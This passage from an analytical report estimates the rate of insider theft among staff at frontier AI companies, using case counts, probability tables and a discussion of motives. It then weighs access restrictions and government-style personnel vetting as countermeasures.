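Monitoring can also damage trust. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that strict agreements may put off recruits, and that employees who think their employer is watching them may become less loyal. In ACFE's study, tips exposed far more frauds than software did, and more than half of the tips came from employees. If intrusive monitoring makes employees less willing to report a colleague, a firm could miss more cases for lack of tips than its software finds. This is speculative, but firms should consider the risk when buying monitoring software.

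A firm can run several checks in a row, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single alarm. Suppose an analyst investigates each of the 54 or so flagged employees and clears 90% of the honest ones, but also 10% of the thieves. About four thieves and five honest people remain, so almost half of the people the firm then questions are guilty. However, the two checks together miss almost one thief in five.

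A second check helps much less if it relies on evidence similar to the first. An engineer who is fixing an urgent fault may download unusual files and also work at odd hours, and so fail both checks for the same innocent reason. If the analyst clears only half of the honest staff, 25 of them remain and only about one flag in seven is correct. A useful second check adds new evidence, such as a project manager's answer on whether the engineer needed the files. However, asking the manager reveals that the firm suspects the engineer.

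Employers can also screen applicants before hiring them. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) reports that 88% of the fraudsters in ACFE's analysis had passed their background checks without a red flag. The other 12% were hired despite one. Like the figures on spies with clearances, these leave out the applicants whom screening turned away. But a check at hiring can't detect an intention that forms later, as it usually did in the British study.

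Extra checks can also throw away a correct alarm, as happened when Google's investigator accepted Ding's signed assurance.

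## What the patterns imply for frontier AI staff

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have had few public cases of insider theft. From 2022 to late 2026, one person, Linwei Ding, was convicted, and at least four others faced accusations. xAI accused two former engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking its code, although a judge dismissed the suit that named Fraiture. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan with secretly recording conversations at OpenAI, not with theft. In October 2026, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

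Several other incidents don't belong in the count. In March 2026 Anthropic released some of its own source code by mistake (Ball, 2026, *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*). An intern in China allegedly sabotaged the training of a model (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026), but sabotage is not theft. Two sisters who had worked at Google face charges of stealing secrets about mobile processors (San Jose Inside, *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*). Counting the sisters would mean adding Google's many phone and chip engineers to the denominator.

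In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This case is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the contractor meant to let the group in.

### A rate from five cases

The companies don't publish how many of their staff have access to frontier AI secrets, and their payrolls have grown quickly, by thousands of people, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The rates below are therefore based on an assumed average of 5,000 people over five years, or 25,000 person-years. The true figure could easily be half or twice that.

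If thefts happen independently and at a steady rate, their number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. With one conviction observed, the 95% interval for the expected number of convictions is 0.025 to 5.6. If the expected number were 0.025, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing any convictions, and if it were 5.6, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none.

| Cases, 2022–2026 | Number | Rate per million person-years | 95% interval |
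|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 1 | 40 | 1 to 223 |
| Accused only | 4 | 160 | 44 to 410 |
| Both | 5 | 200 | 65 to 467 |

The upper limit for convictions is about 220 times the lower one. Allowing for the uncertain headcount widens the conviction interval to 0.5 to 450 per million, and the interval for all five cases to about 30 to 930 per million. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the cases are not fully independent; xAI named Li and Fraiture in the same lawsuit.

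The central figure of 200 per million is about five times the rate of federal suits accusing technical workers in general, 41 per million. This is weak evidence that AI staff steal more, because reporters follow AI companies closely and cover accusations that would go unnoticed at a less prominent company. The five cases also include a criminal charge that is not for theft, and nobody would be calculating this rate without striking cases to prompt it.

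### The chance of at least one thief

The general rates are a better starting point because they come from more cases. If each of *N* people has the same probability *p* of stealing in a given year, and each decides independently, then

P(at least one thief in a year) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table applies this to a company where 2,000 people have access to valuable secrets. A *p* of 1 in 100,000 is near the top of the estimated range for spying by Americans with clearances. The other three values fall within the range for taking secrets for a rival's use, and 1 in 2,500 is the working estimate.

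| Probability per person per year | Expected thieves per year | At least one in a year | At least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.8 | 55% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% | Over 99% |

A company of this size should therefore expect an employee to steal technology for a rival eventually, even though nearly all its staff are honest. It could reasonably hope to avoid a spy for years, unless foreign interest in AI makes spying much more common among its staff than among people with security clearances.

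The independence assumption is doubtful, because insiders sometimes recruit each other, as some of those in CERT's file did. If thieves always came in pairs, then at 1 in 1,000 the company would still expect two thieves a year, but as one pair, and the chance of at least one theft in a year would fall from 86% to 63%. Collusion therefore makes years with a theft less common but more damaging, since two people can often get access to more material than one person can.

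Splitting the same staff among more companies doesn't change the expected number of thieves. If 1 in 10,000 employees steals secrets each year, each of four 500-person companies would have about a 5% annual chance of a theft, and the chance of a theft at one or more of them would still be 18%. But each thief could reach only one company's secrets, which matters most if the companies have different secrets. If all four have similar models, a foreign state needs to succeed at only one, and it can choose the one with the weakest security.

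The same arithmetic applies inside a company. If only 50 of the 2,000 staff can reach the model weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.5%, compared with 18% for the whole staff. Restricting access lowers the risk without anyone having to guess who is dishonest.

### What might raise or lower the rate

#### Moves between rivals

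Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the law voids almost all non-compete agreements. Staff there change jobs often, and CERT's cases suggest that people who take technology tend to do so around the time they change jobs. But an engineer who can lawfully take years of experience to a rival has less need to take files. Employers who can't enforce non-compete agreements may also rely more on trade-secret suits, which would raise the number of accusations even if the amount of theft stayed the same.

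Most moves produce no accusation. OpenAI employs more than 400 former Apple staff, according to The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*. Apple's July 2026 lawsuit named only two of them as defendants. Apple accuses one, Chang Liu, of keeping a company laptop and downloading confidential files after he left. It also alleges that OpenAI encouraged applicants to study confidential material before their interviews. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

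When a recruit volunteers a secret to a new employer, the legal risk may fall mainly on the recruit, with little on the employer. In dismissing xAI's suit against OpenAI, Judge Rita Lin held that passively receiving a secret does not count as acquiring it, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. OpenAI has since asked for more than $1 million in legal fees from xAI. If it gets them, other companies may hesitate to sue, and fewer thefts will become public.

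#### Pay and equity

Some AI researchers have received offers worth nine figures over several years, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). Someone with such an offer has little reason to risk prison for a bribe, and a rival that can afford to make such an offer can lawfully hire the person who has the knowledge it wants. Engineers who don't yet have such offers may be more tempted to steal because, like Ding, they could use a former employer's work to look more valuable than they are.

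Stock that has not yet vested should discourage theft, since a dismissal could cost an employee millions of dollars. This deterrent weakens once the stock vests or the employee sells it. Unvested stock could also persuade an unhappy employee to stay longer and keep access to everything. The net effect on theft is unknown.

#### Foreign states

The best evidence that governments recruit staff at technology companies comes from social media companies. A court sentenced Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, to 42 months in prison for spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he passed on information about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

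AI companies expect similar approaches. In OpenAI's training sessions, staff have heard about a spy who befriends an employee at a playground, bringing a child along each time. Mint reports that Anthropic and Google have also warned their staff. The training scenario doesn't show how often such approaches happen. Randy Watt, whose firm carries out security assessments, says that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That would imply a detection probability of about one in seven, which is plausible for classic espionage, but he offers no data for it.

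AI secrets may also be more useful to a foreign state than many other trade secrets. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024) that a thief with chip designs still needs the means to make the chips, whereas AI code can be put to new uses quickly. This is true of finished software, but a training method is of little use without large numbers of chips.

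#### Moral disagreement

Some AI staff believe their employer is endangering the public. They might resign, complain internally, leak documents or, in an extreme case, publish model weights. These acts need separate labels, as the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner shows.

Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that he later shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had sent a document about safety to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive.

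Even if OpenAI was right that he leaked something, this was not the kind of theft that CERT or prosecutors usually deal with. Nobody accused him of taking technology for a rival, his own company or a foreign state, so he does not belong among the five cases above. Including people like him would mix confidentiality disputes with theft, and could make staff who raise security concerns look like security risks.

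An employee who disagrees with their employer might publish a model's weights on principle, without earning anything, and every rival and foreign state could then copy the model. Disagreement could also reduce theft, if employees who doubt that their employer is cautious enough are especially unwilling to give its technology to someone they trust even less. No study has measured either effect.

### Ideas, documents, code and weights

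The chance of a serious loss depends on what the thief takes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights. These insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

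The table combines that argument with the cases in the public record. Its middle columns are rough judgements, not measurements.

| What leaves | How easily a person can carry it | How likely the employer is to notice | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Very easily, in memory | Very unlikely | Researchers to develop them and chips to train a model |
| Documents | Easily | Possible, if someone checks the logs | Engineers who can apply them, and often the hardware |
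| Code | Fairly easily | More likely, especially for a large collection | Data, chips and time to train a model |
| Weights | With difficulty, because the files are very large | Most likely, if few people have access | Enough chips to run the model |

Ideas can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A company with a year's lead in methods could therefore get the same result with about a third of the computing power. A rival that learned those methods could close much of the gap, and the company might never find out why.

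None of the five public cases clearly involves model weights. Developers may be protecting weights better, but thefts of weights should be rarer anyway because fewer people have access to them. Thefts of ideas would hardly ever appear in the public record, so the known cases probably overstate the share of losses that involve files.

### What developers say they can stop

An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defined five security levels, each matched to a more capable kind of attacker than the last. It gave companies a common way to state which attackers they could stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly the third level, a level that should disrupt criminal gangs and ordinary insiders but not nation-states.

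An insider who works with a foreign intelligence service falls between those categories. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the measures were meant to stop. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading developers have acknowledged that their current defences cannot stop such insiders. These admissions are useful because companies have a commercial reason to claim the opposite. They also mean that the absence of known spies at these companies is poor evidence that there are none.

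OpenAI tightened access to information in 2025. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the company installed fingerprint scanners and required staff to be formally admitted to a sensitive project before discussing it, a practice it called "information tenting". Some teams complained that this slowed their work.

The restrictions seem to have been uneven. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters in 2026 that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and that the shared one doesn't contain the weights. If both accounts are true, a dishonest engineer could not have taken a finished model from the shared repository but could have learned a lot about how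 OpenAI builds its products.

In August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. In November OpenAI announced that the security firm Cathedral would help test its defences using OpenAI's models. Such tests are good at finding software flaws an intruder could exploit, but are less likely to reveal an employee misusing access the company meant to grant.

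Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports that Google makes some engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside phones and computers are banned. The charges against the two sisters suggest a reason for the ban. Prosecutors allege that after Google detected one sister's file transfers and cut off her access in August 2023, she signed an affidavit saying she had shared nothing. She and her husband then allegedly photographed hundreds of screens of confidential information over several months. If this is true, Google's software caught the file transfers, but the company accepted a false signed assurance, as it did with Ding a few months later.

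### NSPM-11 and the Commerce Department's letter

The US government has offered to help companies vet their staff. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, or until early October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

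The offer is voluntary. The memorandum contains no rules on which employees a company should vet, what should disqualify them, or who makes the final decision. Agencies could provide anywhere from almost no help to a great deal.

A week later the Commerce Department took a much blunter approach, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Its own foreign employees also lost access because of their nationality, regardless of their conduct. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after almost three weeks, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, but it could impose similar ones on another model.

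### Should AI companies vet staff like a government?

In government-style vetting, investigators look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and outside interests as well as their criminal record, and may keep checking after the person is hired. Just Security proposes a graded version for AI companies, in which most staff would need only a basic check. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would face questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the closest scrutiny.

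The main argument for government vetting is that governments have information that companies lack. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign service, which no employer could discover from a CV. Repeated checks could also pick up changes after hiring, such as a second job. If staff had been required to declare outside businesses, Ding would at least have had to lie again to conceal his.

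Vetting would do less to prevent the most common serious thefts. On the working estimate, taking secrets for a rival is about 30 times as common as spying by people with clearances, even using the highest estimate for spying. An engineer who later copies code before joining a competitor may have no debts, no foreign contacts and no plan to steal when an investigator interviews them. A clearance doesn't rule out spying either, since many of the people in Herbig's study had one.

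Much of the burden of vetting would also fall on honest applicants. At 13 spies per million a year, a company with 2,000 staff would have one new spy about every 38 years. If vetting wrongly rejected 5% of honest people, it would turn away about 100 of them while filling those jobs. Foreign interest in AI could make spying ten times more common, or roughly one new spy every four years. The case for vetting would then be much stronger, but most of the people rejected would still be innocent.

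Foreign-born researchers would be most at risk of being wrongly rejected, because investigators treat foreign ties as a warning sign. About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures that Just Security cites. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that excluding people by nationality would push talent elsewhere and speed up China's efforts to build its own capacity. A company that drove these researchers away could lose more expertise to its rivals than it would through theft.

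In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant generally has to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but an engineer rejected on secret evidence could not correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name.

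*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and specialists. It recommends personnel vetting, but the experts did not rate vetting among the ten most important areas. Some of the paper's researchers work for firms that sell AI security services, though this gives them no obvious reason to play down vetting.

The case for vetting is strongest for the small group who can reach the weights. If that group has 50 members, the same 5% error rate would wrongly exclude two or three people, who could do other work at the company, while a single spy in the group could do enormous harm. For the other 1,950, limiting what each person can see is probably better than vetting, because it also reduces what an engineer leaving for a rival can take. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting ideas from the most capable states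 would require isolated buildings and limits on travel and communication, which would make it harder for researchers to have the conversations that produce new ideas.
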